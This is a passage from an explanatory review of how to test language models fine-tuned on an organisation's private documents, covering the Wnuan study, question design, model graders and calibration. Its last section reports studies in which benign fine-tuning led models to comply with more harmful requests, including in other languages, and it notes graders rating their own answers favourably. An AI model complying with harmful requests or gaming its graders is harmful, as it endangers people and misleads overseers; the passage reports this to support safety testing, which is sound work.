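These scores are far enough above chance to show some learning, though less than the percentages may suggest. With four options per question, a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score 50 per cent. Hathidara and colleagues compared the results with random guessing but not with the untrained Gemma model. A language model wrote the questions and the wrong options, and a model that knows nothing about a tool may do better than chance by choosing the option that sounds most plausible. Running the untrained model on the same 1,300 questions would have shown whether it does.

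The private catalogue results also cover only the first stage of training. On the public catalogue, a second stage taught the models to name the right tool for a user's request, and in the basic version of Gemma3-4B it cut accuracy on four-option questions from 55.4 to 31.4 per cent. With the LoRA recipe later used on the private catalogue, accuracy fell only from 44.8 to 41.7 per cent.

### Wnuan: 707 questions from one enterprise

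In *Wnuan*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of training and testing a model on one enterprise's policies, technical standards and operating procedures. One of them works for Beijing District Heating Group, and most of the others are at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their software turned documents from 5,648 file locations into questions and answers, and filtering left 221,294 training examples. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-32B on these examples, adding about half as many general ones to limit the loss of general ability.

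They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a grader model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For this stage they used only the 56,147 training questions that the fine-tuned model still got wrong. In a controlled comparison, training on these questions beat training on a random selection of the same size by about 3 percentage points.

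Internal staff wrote the 707 test questions from 217 documents. The questions cover general knowledge (160), operational scenarios (370) and standards and specifications (177). Staff checked that each question was relevant to the work, made sense without the document and had a definite answer, and experts then reviewed the set. The model answered without access to the documents. Up to three language models graded each answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. On a sample of answers, these grades agreed with an in-house expert's judgement of whether the answer was acceptable 90.5 per cent of the time.

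The main score is the acceptable-answer rate, the share of answers that are correct or partially correct. It was 52.76 per cent for the untrained model, 80.06 per cent after fine-tuning and 91.51 per cent after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made 101 unacceptable answers acceptable and 20 acceptable answers unacceptable. On a separate set of 900 questions it raised the rate from 76.89 to 89.00 per cent, so the gain does not depend on one set of questions. In another experiment, training on the raw text cut into fixed windows gave 52.33 per cent, no better than no training, while training on question-answer pairs from the documents gave 83.45 per cent with 28 per cent more computation. The raw-text result agrees with what Yang and colleagues found when they trained on raw articles.

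The acceptable-answer rate counts a partial answer the same as a complete one. For a nurse, an answer that states the waiting time but omits the exception for children is not acceptable. Shi and colleagues also report an average score in which a partial answer counts for half. If $c$ is the share of fully correct answers and $p$ the share of partial answers, the acceptable-answer rate is $c+p$ and the average score is $c+p/2$, so $c$ is twice the average score minus the acceptable-answer rate.

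| Model | Acceptable | Fully correct | Partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 52.8% | 27.9% | 24.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 80.1% | 45.7% | 34.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 65.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), untrained | 60.4% | 32.7% | 27.7% |
| After fine-tuning with LoRA | 81.2% | 49.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4, questions only | 67.8% | 39.5% | 28.3% |

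On this stricter measure, the final model got about two thirds of the questions right. Fine-tuning raised the share of acceptable answers by 27 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 11, but for fully correct answers, fine-tuning added 18 points and reinforcement learning 20. The remaining mistakes often involved exact numbers, dates, responsible departments and omitted conditions, which are the details people usually consult such documents for.

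The DeepSeek rows are among the few published results for a model much larger than 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, DeepSeek and the smaller Qwen model scored about the same. Shi and colleagues trained the two differently and didn't apply reinforcement learning to DeepSeek, so the table can't show how much size matters.

### What GPT-5.4 could answer without the documents

Shi and colleagues also put the questions, which were written from the enterprise's documents, to six commercial models that had seen neither the documents nor the reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still gave acceptable answers to 67.75 per cent of the questions, and the other five models scored between 42.86 and 62.94 per cent.

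Even if GPT-5.4 got all 160 general-knowledge questions right, it must also have given acceptable answers to at least 319 of the other 547, or 58 per cent. Companies in the same industry often follow similar procedures and the same public standards, and a sensible general answer to an operational question often earns at least partial credit.

Private training still added a lot. The final Wnuan model failed only 60 questions, so it must have given acceptable answers to at least 168 of the 228 that GPT-5.4 failed. An owner could publish the score on the questions that a strong general model gets wrong. On Wnuan that score is between 74 and 100 per cent, and it would be a better measure of private knowledge than the overall score of 91.51.

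A strong general model is a useful comparison in addition to the base model because it shows how much of the test requires the documents. GPT-5.4 beat the untrained Qwen model by 15 points, so screening the questions with Qwen alone would have left in many that a better-informed model can answer. However, using an outside model means sending it the questions, which can themselves reveal private information. For example, "How long after the second dose should staff wait on the new trial?" reveals that there is a trial. If the questions must stay secret, testers have to use the best open-weight model they can run themselves.

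### Documents in training and documents held out

Wnuan measures how well the model learned the documents it trained on, and Shi and colleagues state that it does not cover documents outside that collection. Before training, they found exact copies of 698 of the 707 test questions in their pool of training questions, which is surprising because staff wrote the test questions independently of the automated process. They removed the copies, but a close paraphrase probably remained for 458 of the test questions. For each of these, the most similar training question still scored 0.90 or more on a similarity measure where identical texts score 1.

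This is a reasonable way to test recall. Nobody can expect a model to know the waiting time in a procedure that it has never seen. Yet without a document holdout (whole documents kept out of training), the owner can't tell how much of a higher score comes from the documents' facts and how much from learning the house style or the sort of answer that graders like. The events held out of *FictionalQA* show that the second effect can be large. A simple correction is

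$$\text{gain from the documents} = (\text{trained}_{\text{after}} - \text{trained}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{held out}_{\text{after}} - \text{held out}_{\text{before}}),$$

where each term is the score on questions about that group of documents. Suppose a model rises from 30 to 75 per cent on procedures in its training data and from 30 to 45 on procedures held out. Of the 45-point gain, 15 points probably have nothing to do with the particular procedures.

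The owner should choose the held-out documents at random but keep related documents together. If the hospital holds out procedure 14 but trains on the e-mail that announced it, the training slides and last year's version, the model has already seen most of its content. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoid this by splitting by event, so that all documents about an event are either used for training or held out. They also tried a split that leaves some documents about each event in training, which is useful for checking whether the model can use a fact when it appears in a new text.

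Holding out documents also leaves the tested model without some that users need. The owner can train a final model on everything, but the test was run on a different model. For most collections, it is enough to hold out a small random sample and let users reach those documents through retrieval.

Documents written after the training date are a ready-made holdout. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, do something similar with scientific papers. Every six months they build a new test from recent papers, use it once and then publish it as expired. They generate the questions automatically by shuffling sentences, removing them or asking for the next passage. When they regenerated one set 32 times, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a standard deviation of less than one point. No expert has to write these questions, which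 helps when few people have clearance. But a model can put the sentences of a procedure in order without knowing whether the waiting time they give is right.

### Questions that expose particular failures

A language model can draft questions quickly, but people who use the documents should decide which ones to keep. *ShowTellArena* (2026), a test of whether models understand business workflows, notes in passing that during its development, plausible machine-written questions sometimes tested generic business knowledge or left out the exception that mattered. It doesn't report how often this happened. Still, an experienced nurse knows which detail of procedure 14 would change what she does, while a model that has only read the procedure may not.

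**Paraphrases.** The test should include several wordings of each question, including the short, careless ones that staff type. Old search logs and help-desk messages are a good source of these. In the public part of *ToolSense*, versions of Gemma3-4B included the right tool among fifty suggestions for 90 to 96 per cent of long, detailed requests like those in their training. For short, realistic requests the figure was 27 to 44 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent for an ordinary search system from OpenAI. Retraining one version on short requests raised its score on them from 43.8 to 87.8 per cent, but its score on long requests fell by 9 points and its knowledge of what the tools do dropped almost to chance. Some questions should also be reversed, so that the test includes both how long a procedure's wait is and which procedure sets a forty-minute wait.

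**Superseded versions.** If the interval was thirty minutes last year and is forty now, the reference answer should include both numbers and note that thirty is out of date. Graders can then count outdated answers separately from invented ones. The two errors need different fixes, since an outdated answer often points to old files in the training data. Some questions should give a date and others should omit it, because staff usually mean the current rule without saying so. Wnuan has no split by date, so it doesn't show how well a model distinguishes between versions.

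The most informative questions are ones that the private documents answer differently from public sources. If national guidelines recommend an hour and a hospital requires forty minutes, a model relying on general knowledge will answer "an hour", so "forty minutes" is good evidence that the model learned the hospital's rule. A second question about the national guideline shows whether the private rule has replaced the public one in the model.

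Documents can also conflict with each other, as intelligence reports often do, and the best answer then gives both accounts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on little-known public facts with several verified accounts. A response counts as complete if it gives all of them, as partial if it gives some, and as failed if it gives none or includes a wrong one. With $C$ and $P$ for the shares of complete and partial responses, the completeness of the responses that contain no error is

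$$K = \frac{C}{C+P}.$$

A model that always picks one report and ignores the other would have a $K$ of zero, although a metric like Wnuan's would count all its answers as acceptable.

**Questions across several documents.** Answering a question may require the waiting time from procedure 14 and the list of exempt patients from procedure 22. To check that the question needs both, testers can give the base model one procedure at a time and drop the question if either is enough. *FDARxBench* (2026), which uses US drug labels, includes questions that need two passages. Models answer its questions under four conditions: without the label, with the whole label, with passages that a search system found, and with only the passages that contain the answer. Comparing the last two conditions shows whether errors come from the search or from the model's reading.

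That distinction would have helped with Wnuan. When Shi and colleagues gave each model five passages from a search system, the untrained model's share of acceptable answers rose from 52.76 to 72.98 per cent, but the final model's fell from 91.51 to 81.75. The final model lost 21 points on the 274 questions for which no passage came from the right area of the business, and fewer than 3 on the rest. Irrelevant passages seem to have led it away from answers it could give without them, although the researchers didn't record which passages contained the answer. Anyone who plans to combine training with retrieval should test the two together.

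The test should include some questions that the collection doesn't answer, such as the waiting time in a procedure that doesn't exist, or the dose for children when the procedure covers only adults. The correct response is that the documents don't specify it. These questions should look just like the others, and each should be paired with a similar question that the documents do answer, because otherwise a model could do well by declining everything. They are laborious to check, since someone has to search the whole collection to confirm that an answer is missing, while one page is enough to confirm an answer that exists. Staff chose the Wnuan questions for their definite answers, so the scores are little evidence of how the model behaves when the documents don't contain an answer.

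### Keeping the test secret and fixed

Keeping a private test secret helps prevent contamination but makes the results harder to trust. As *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues, outsiders who cannot see a test cannot tell why a score changed, and a developer can still try many versions in private and publish only the best result. An owner under pressure to deploy is tempted to do the same.

As a safeguard, *ShowTellArena* recommends fixing the questions, the system's settings, the number of repetitions, the stopping rule and the marking before collecting any results. Shi and colleagues reserved their 707 questions for the final evaluation and used the other 900 during development. They also published the first characters of a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file. Editing the file changes the fingerprint, so an auditor who gains access later can confirm that the test is the same. The published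 characters reveal nothing about the questions.

### How many questions are enough

Seven hundred questions give less information than they seem to when many come from the same document. A model that learned procedure 14 well will probably answer all the questions about it, and a model that never learned it will fail most of them. If each document supplies $m$ questions and answers within a document have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth about

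$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Wnuan has 707 questions from 217 documents, or 3.26 per document. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1.68 and the effective sample is about 420. The 95 per cent margin around the final score of 91.51 per cent then grows from about 2.1 points either way to about 2.7.

The true effect of having several questions per document can be larger. Shi and colleagues calculated intervals in two ways, by repeatedly resampling individual questions and by resampling whole documents with all their questions. For the 27-point gain from fine-tuning, the interval was 23.2 to 31.5 points when they resampled questions and 19.7 to 34.2 when they resampled documents. The second interval is 1.74 times as wide, which corresponds to an effective sample of only about 230 questions. If every document had the same number of questions,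 that would require a correlation of about 0.9 between questions from the same document, so a few documents probably supplied a large share of the questions. For the later gain from reinforcement learning, the two intervals were nearly the same.

Spreading questions over many documents therefore makes the results more precise. With a correlation of 0.3, two questions from each of 150 documents give about as much information as 230 independent questions, while ten from each of 30 documents give about as much as 80. Three paraphrases of one question add little to the sample. Results for small categories are especially imprecise. If a model correctly answers 80 per cent of 30 questions about superseded versions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points in each direction, even if the questions are independent.

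For serious errors, such as a wrong dose, the owner wants to see no failures at all. A test without failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent for 300 trials gives

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

so the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials, which means that a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

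The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. With the clustering assumed above for Wnuan, 300 questions provide about as much information as 180 independent ones, so the upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect result is about 1.7 per cent. Asking the same 30 questions ten times each would also produce 300 answers, but they would provide almost no evidence about how the model would answer a thirty-first question. A model that passes without a mistake could still have a failure rate of 1 per cent, which would mean about five wrong answers a day in a hospital whose staff ask 500 dosing questions daily.

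## Scoring answers when few people may read the documents

Measuring those failure rates requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A marker has to decide whether "about three quarters of an hour" is close enough to forty minutes, and whether an answer that leaves out the exception for children is incomplete or dangerous. The owner can ask authorised experts, run another language model as a grader inside the secure environment, or check each claim in an answer against the source passage. Experts are usually the most reliable option and the scarcest, so it makes sense for them to mark a sample and use it to check the automated marking of the rest.

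### How far experts agree

An expert who spends three minutes on each answer needs about 35 hours to mark the answers to Wnuan's 707 questions, and has to repeat the work for every new version of the model.

Experts also disagree with each other, and a simple percentage hides how much. Two nurses who each approve 90 per cent of answers at random will agree on 82 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

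$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark five models' short answers to medical study questions. The physicians could see a reference answer, yet the average kappa between pairs was only 0.612. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, reports no higher agreement among three legal experts, who reached 0.49 on a weighted version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about legislation, two of the researchers reached 0.88. They had an official answer and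 the relevant legal documents, which probably left less to judgement.

Borderline answers cause much of the disagreement between markers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether a model's answer met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. How strict each physician was explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation, so replacing a harsh marker would not have helped much. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. An owner can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by adding missing context to questions and clarifying their wording before marking begins, although wording explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

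If two experts have permission to read the documents, both should mark the same hundred or so answers. Their agreement gives a realistic standard for a model grader.

### Graders inside the secure environment

A model grader receives the question, the reference answer and the adapted model's answer, and returns a label. Since this material can be as sensitive as the documents, the grader has to run on the owner's machines. Shi and colleagues had two locally deployed models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.5, mark each Wnuan answer. If they disagreed, a third local model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also marked it, and the median of the three marks was the final score.

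These are large models to run on a closed network, but a small one may be enough. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, Qwen3-8B matched physicians' judgements slightly better than a strict grader based on GPT-5.1. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.777 on a score that weights met and unmet criteria equally, the GPT-5.1 grader averaged 0.759, and a grader that the researchers developed for the task reached 0.826. Several graders may also do better than one. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law, cites a gain of up to 0.15 in weighted kappa from pooling three models over using the best one alone.

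The best grader that Philipp and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash, came close to the physicians' standard, with a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709. But four of five models marked their own answers more favourably than graders from other model families did. This is a good reason for an owner with one good open model on a closed network not to use it as both the model to adapt and the grader, though doing so will be tempting.

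Shi and colleagues avoided that by choosing final graders from developers other than Qwen's. But these three graders had also picked the questions for Wnuan's reinforcement learning, by finding answers they considered wrong. Some of the later improvement could therefore come from answers that suit these graders better. A different model supplied the training rewards, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

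Graders seldom abstain when they can't judge an answer. When Philipp and colleagues gave graders and physicians the option to abstain, seven of the nine graders did so on at most 0.51 per cent of answers, while physicians abstained more often on questions they found harder. For a hospital, disagreement between two graders is probably a better signal than abstention that a nurse should check the answer.

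A grader may also mark from its general knowledge instead of the reference answer. To check for this, testers can give it answers with planted errors, such as "an hour" from the public guideline where procedure 14 specifies forty minutes. This takes little expert time, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the adapted model's own.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The third option splits an answer into separate claims and looks for each one in the source passage. It can show an expert which sentence lacks support. But it also wrongly flags true details that a closed-book model adds from other documents. For example, a checker that has only procedure 14 will flag a correct detail from procedure 22.

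Checking the claims in an answer can't reveal what the answer left out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made flawed copies of medical notes based on recorded consultations, each with a fact removed, added or altered. They tested whether eight grader designs scored each flawed copy below its original, where guessing would give 0.5. The graders achieved 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Changing the wording of the instructions or letting several graders vote did not make the graders usable.

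It helped to reverse the task, so that a model first listed the facts established in the consultation and then checked whether the note included each one. One version caught 24.6 per cent of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the sound ones, while another caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. Both still missed most omissions.

A private test has an advantage here, because an expert can write the list of required facts once, along with the reference answer, and a grader can use it to check every later version of the model. For procedure 14, the list might contain the forty minutes, the dose it follows and the exception for children. The expert should write the list from the procedure itself, since existing summaries may be wrong. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes against the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in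 each note.

### How Wnuan checked its graders

Shi and colleagues chose 150 answers from the version of Wnuan that had been fine-tuned but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The graders had marked 50 of them correct, 50 partially correct and 50 incorrect. One expert, whose job includes interpreting the enterprise's governing documents, marked the answers independently. Three answers had no overall label, which left 147.

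The expert and the graders agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 133 cases, or 90.5 per cent (95 per cent interval 85.7 to 94.6). Kappa was 0.796, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 53 per cent agreement. This agreement is good compared with that among the physicians and lawyers above, although those raters mostly faced different tasks.

The comparison with the expert supports the acceptable-answer rate better than it supports finer distinctions. On the three-way label, the graders matched the expert on only 103 of 147 answers; they were more generous on 31 and stricter on 13. Of the 44 mismatches, 14 were about whether the answer was acceptable, and the other 30 were between correct and partially correct. In two of the 14, one side said correct and the other incorrect. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the answer was fully correct in 32 cases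 and agreed in 115, or 78 per cent. This makes the earlier estimate that the final model got about two thirds of the questions fully right less certain than its acceptable-answer rate, and the estimate may be a little high.

Kappa also becomes hard to interpret when nearly every answer gets the same mark, as *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) notes in a study of legal summaries. If an expert and a grader each accept 95 of 100 answers and agree on 94 of the 100, kappa is only 0.37. For a model as good as the final Wnuan, an owner should publish the full table of agreements and disagreements alongside kappa.

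### Correcting the hallucination rate

Shi and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it contains unsupported facts. The automatic marking did worse at detecting these. It flagged 65.7 per cent of the answers that the expert considered hallucinated (recall), and the expert agreed with 86.8 per cent of its flags (precision).

These two figures can correct a measured rate. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision leaves the real hallucinations among the flags, and dividing by recall adds the ones that the grader missed:

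$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

The graders flagged 238 of the fine-tuned model's 707 answers, or 33.66 per cent. The estimated share of answers with unsupported facts is therefore $0.3366 \times 0.868 / 0.657 \approx 0.44$, or about 314 answers.

Graders can also be too strict. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* agreed with human raters on 88.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, but it accepted only 62.1 per cent of them, while the human raters accepted 72.0 per cent.

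The 44 per cent is a rough estimate. The published precision and recall fit 46 correct flags, 7 false alarms and 24 misses. With only 70 real hallucinations in the sample, the margin on recall is about 11 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 38 to 54 per cent on that basis alone. The sample also contained far more answers marked incorrect than the full test did, and a second expert might have classified some answers differently.

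Precision also depends on how common the error is. If a model hallucinates less, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, even when the grader works exactly as before. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from disease screening that avoids this problem. Let $p$ be the flagged rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound answers that the grader flags. A model with true rate $\theta$ then has $p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$, and so

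$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}.$$

If all 147 answers had a hallucination label, the grader flagged 7 of 77 sound answers, so $f$ is about 0.09. The two formulas give the following results for the three versions of the model.

| Version | Flagged | Using precision and recall | Using recall and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.9% | 87% | just over 100% |
| After fine-tuning | 33.7% | 44% | 43% |
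| After reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 21% | 12% |

The formulas agree for the fine-tuned model, which the expert's sample came from, but differ for the other two. A rate above 100 per cent is impossible, so the grader probably behaves differently on the untrained model's answers, or the small sample gave a wrong estimate of the grader's recall. The ranking of the three models looks reliable because the gaps between them are large. The final model's hallucination rate is still uncertain because no expert labels for its answers have been published.

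*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a grader's calibration from one model for another can put the worse model ahead with apparent confidence. Fiedler measures a grader by $J$, its accuracy on right answers plus its accuracy on wrong ones, minus 1. $J$ is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3. An owner who wants to compare the base model with the adapted one therefore needs expert labels for answers from both.

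### Combining a few expert labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use both kinds of label without estimating recall or false alarms. The grader marks a large set of answers, and an expert marks a separate random sample, which the grader marks as well. Each correct answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0. If $G$ is the grader's average mark on the large set, $g$ its average on the expert's sample and $e$ the expert's own average on that sample, the estimate is

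$$\hat{\theta} = G - (g - e).$$

The second term corrects the overall score for the grader's average error on the expert's sample. Suppose a grader accepts 82 per cent of 2,000 answers from the hospital's model. On a further 150, it accepts 126 and a nurse accepts 114, so its acceptance rate is 8 percentage points too high and the corrected score is 74 per cent.

If the grader and the nurse disagreed on 18 of the 150 answers, the combined estimate has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points either way. The nurse's 150 labels alone would have given a margin of 6.8 points. She would have had to mark about 220 answers to match the combined estimate, so the grader saves a useful but modest amount of work.

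A weight $\lambda$ lets the owner rely less on a poor grader:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = e + \lambda\,(G - g).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 leaves out the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. In the hospital example the best value is about 0.7, which moves the estimate to 74.6 per cent and narrows the margin to 5.3 points. With a suitable weight, the estimate is in theory at least as precise as one from the expert labels alone, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains.

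Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the screening correction that Lee and colleagues recommend. But it needs a random sample of expert-graded answers from the same pool. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the share of right answers differs between the expert's sample and the rest. Wnuan's sample, which has equal numbers of each grade, would need reweighting first. Prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice for an owner who can label some answers from every version of the model.

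### Declining to answer

Under Wnuan's scoring, a model gets no credit for saying it doesn't know. A test that includes questions the documents don't answer needs separate counts for those questions and the ones the documents do answer. Here are invented results for two models on 100 questions of each kind.

| | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: invented | Unanswerable: declined |
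|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 12 | 18 | 40 | 60 |
| Model that always answers | 78 | 22 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The model that always answers looks better on the answerable questions, getting 78 per cent right against the cautious model's 70. If one in ten questions on the ward has no answer in the documents, then out of 1,000 questions the cautious model gives 630 right answers and 148 wrong ones, while the other gives 702 right and 298 wrong. The model that always answers therefore gives 72 more right answers but also 150 more wrong ones.

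The hospital has to decide what a wrong answer costs. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $c$ points, then a model with probability $q$ of being right should answer only when

$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 4 points, the threshold is 80 per cent. Over the 1,000 questions, the cautious model scores 38 points and the other model scores −490.

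### Confidence that matches accuracy

Such a threshold is useful only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. To measure confidence, testers can ask the model for a percentage, use the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, or repeat the question and count how often the answer stays the same. They then group the answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. In this invented example, the model answered 200 questions.

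| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 points |

Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives the expected calibration error, which here is $0.5 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 9$ points. The model's overconfidence matters most in the answers marked "95 per cent", where a nurse would reasonably expect one mistake in twenty but would get one in five.

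A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence scores will help reviewers decide which answers to check. The model got 72 per cent right overall, so if it had assigned 72 per cent confidence to every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but every answer would have had the same score. Accuracy should also rise with confidence, as it does in the table. But even if it does, a model that learned last year's thirty-minute interval may give it every time with high confidence.

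Experts should mark as many as they can of the answers the model is most confident in, because a grader that passes wrong answers can hide overconfidence. If 20 of the 100 most confident answers were wrong and the grader passed 15 of them, the group would appear to be 95 per cent accurate instead of 80, and the model's confidence would look justified.

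## Re-testing refusals and general ability after adaptation

A hospital's adapted model may state the forty-minute rule correctly every time but no longer do something the base model could. Developers train general models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help poisoning a patient, and the hospital's new training can unintentionally weaken that behaviour. The hospital therefore has to repeat the safety and general-ability tests on the adapted model.

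In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken refusals even when the training data contained nothing harmful (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Later studies confirm that this can happen, but the effect varies. Some adapted models refuse much less than before, many hardly change, and a few refuse more.

### How much refusals weaken

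Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on healthcare, legal or financial data. The 216 runs covered several training recipes, each repeated three times. Each resulting model received 200 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model did not refuse after ordinary LoRA training on unaltered data.

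| Model | Before training | Healthcare | Legal | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100.0 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

TinyLlama refused no requests before adaptation, so its refusals could not fall. For Gemma and Llama, the share of requests they did not refuse rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, or about 7 requests in 200. That average includes runs on data with added misleading statements, but the additions made no consistent difference. The largest change was in Gemma after medical training, from 3 unrefused requests to about 24. Paramkusham counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of 24 set phrases near the start, so the unrefused answers include useless and off-topic ones as well as harmful ones.

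Medical training reduced safety more in a test that pressed the model over several turns. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Japanese conversations that start with an innocent question and work towards a request that breaks one of 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Two models graded every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, a medical model fine-tuned from it, scored 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the general model scored 6.40 and the medical model 4.85. The comparisons are useful because each medical model started from the general one it is compared with. But both medical models came from the same developer, so the results are weak evidence about medical training in general.

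A larger comparison found no consistent effect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested models controlling a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and a model grader judged whether its responses violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles. Across 14 pairs, the medical models violated the principles 3.4 percentage points less often than their general counterparts, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.45). Seven of the 14 medical models did better than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models did better, the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models did worse, and MedGemma did worse at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion.

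The different starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Half of the open-weight models in the robot test violated the principles on at least 72.8 per cent of instructions, so many had little room to become less safe. Developers also used different training recipes. A hospital can't rely on an average change close to zero, because its own model might be one of those that got worse.

It is unclear whether larger models keep their refusals better. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more than the 8-billion-parameter one, but in the multilingual experiments described next, models with 3 to 4 billion parameters changed less than those with about 1 billion. None of these studies adapted a current large commercial model.

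### Training and testing in other languages

An organisation's documents may be in a different language from the safety test. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translated them into eight other languages. They used these to fine-tune Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and evaluated 357 models. They tested safety with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of the training data.

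Gemma-3-4B's results on the English test hardly changed after training in English. After training in other languages, it generally refused more of the English requests. But the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model. A hospital in Lisbon that tested this version only in English would have missed this increase.

The smaller Gemma-3-1B became more compliant in English too. It complied with 30.2 per cent of the English requests before training, 65.5 per cent after training in English and 76.8 per cent after training in Hindi. With a gentler LoRA setting, compliance still rose, but only to 44.1 per cent after training in English and 44.8 per cent after training in Hindi.

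### How a safety test can mislead

The first version of Paramkusham's paper contained a scoring error. The software searched for refusal phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but many of Llama's refusals used a curly one, so it counted them as compliance. As a result, Llama's compliance rate after legal training appeared to be 70.2 per cent, when the correct figure was 10.2 per cent. The revised paper explains the mistake, but its closing section still repeats some of the old results.

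Training for a narrow answer format can cause a different false alarm. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on several tasks, including school science questions with single letters as answers. Some models then also answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a Meta model that flags unsafe text, marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful information. For Qwen3-4B, the share of flagged answers rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent after the science training.

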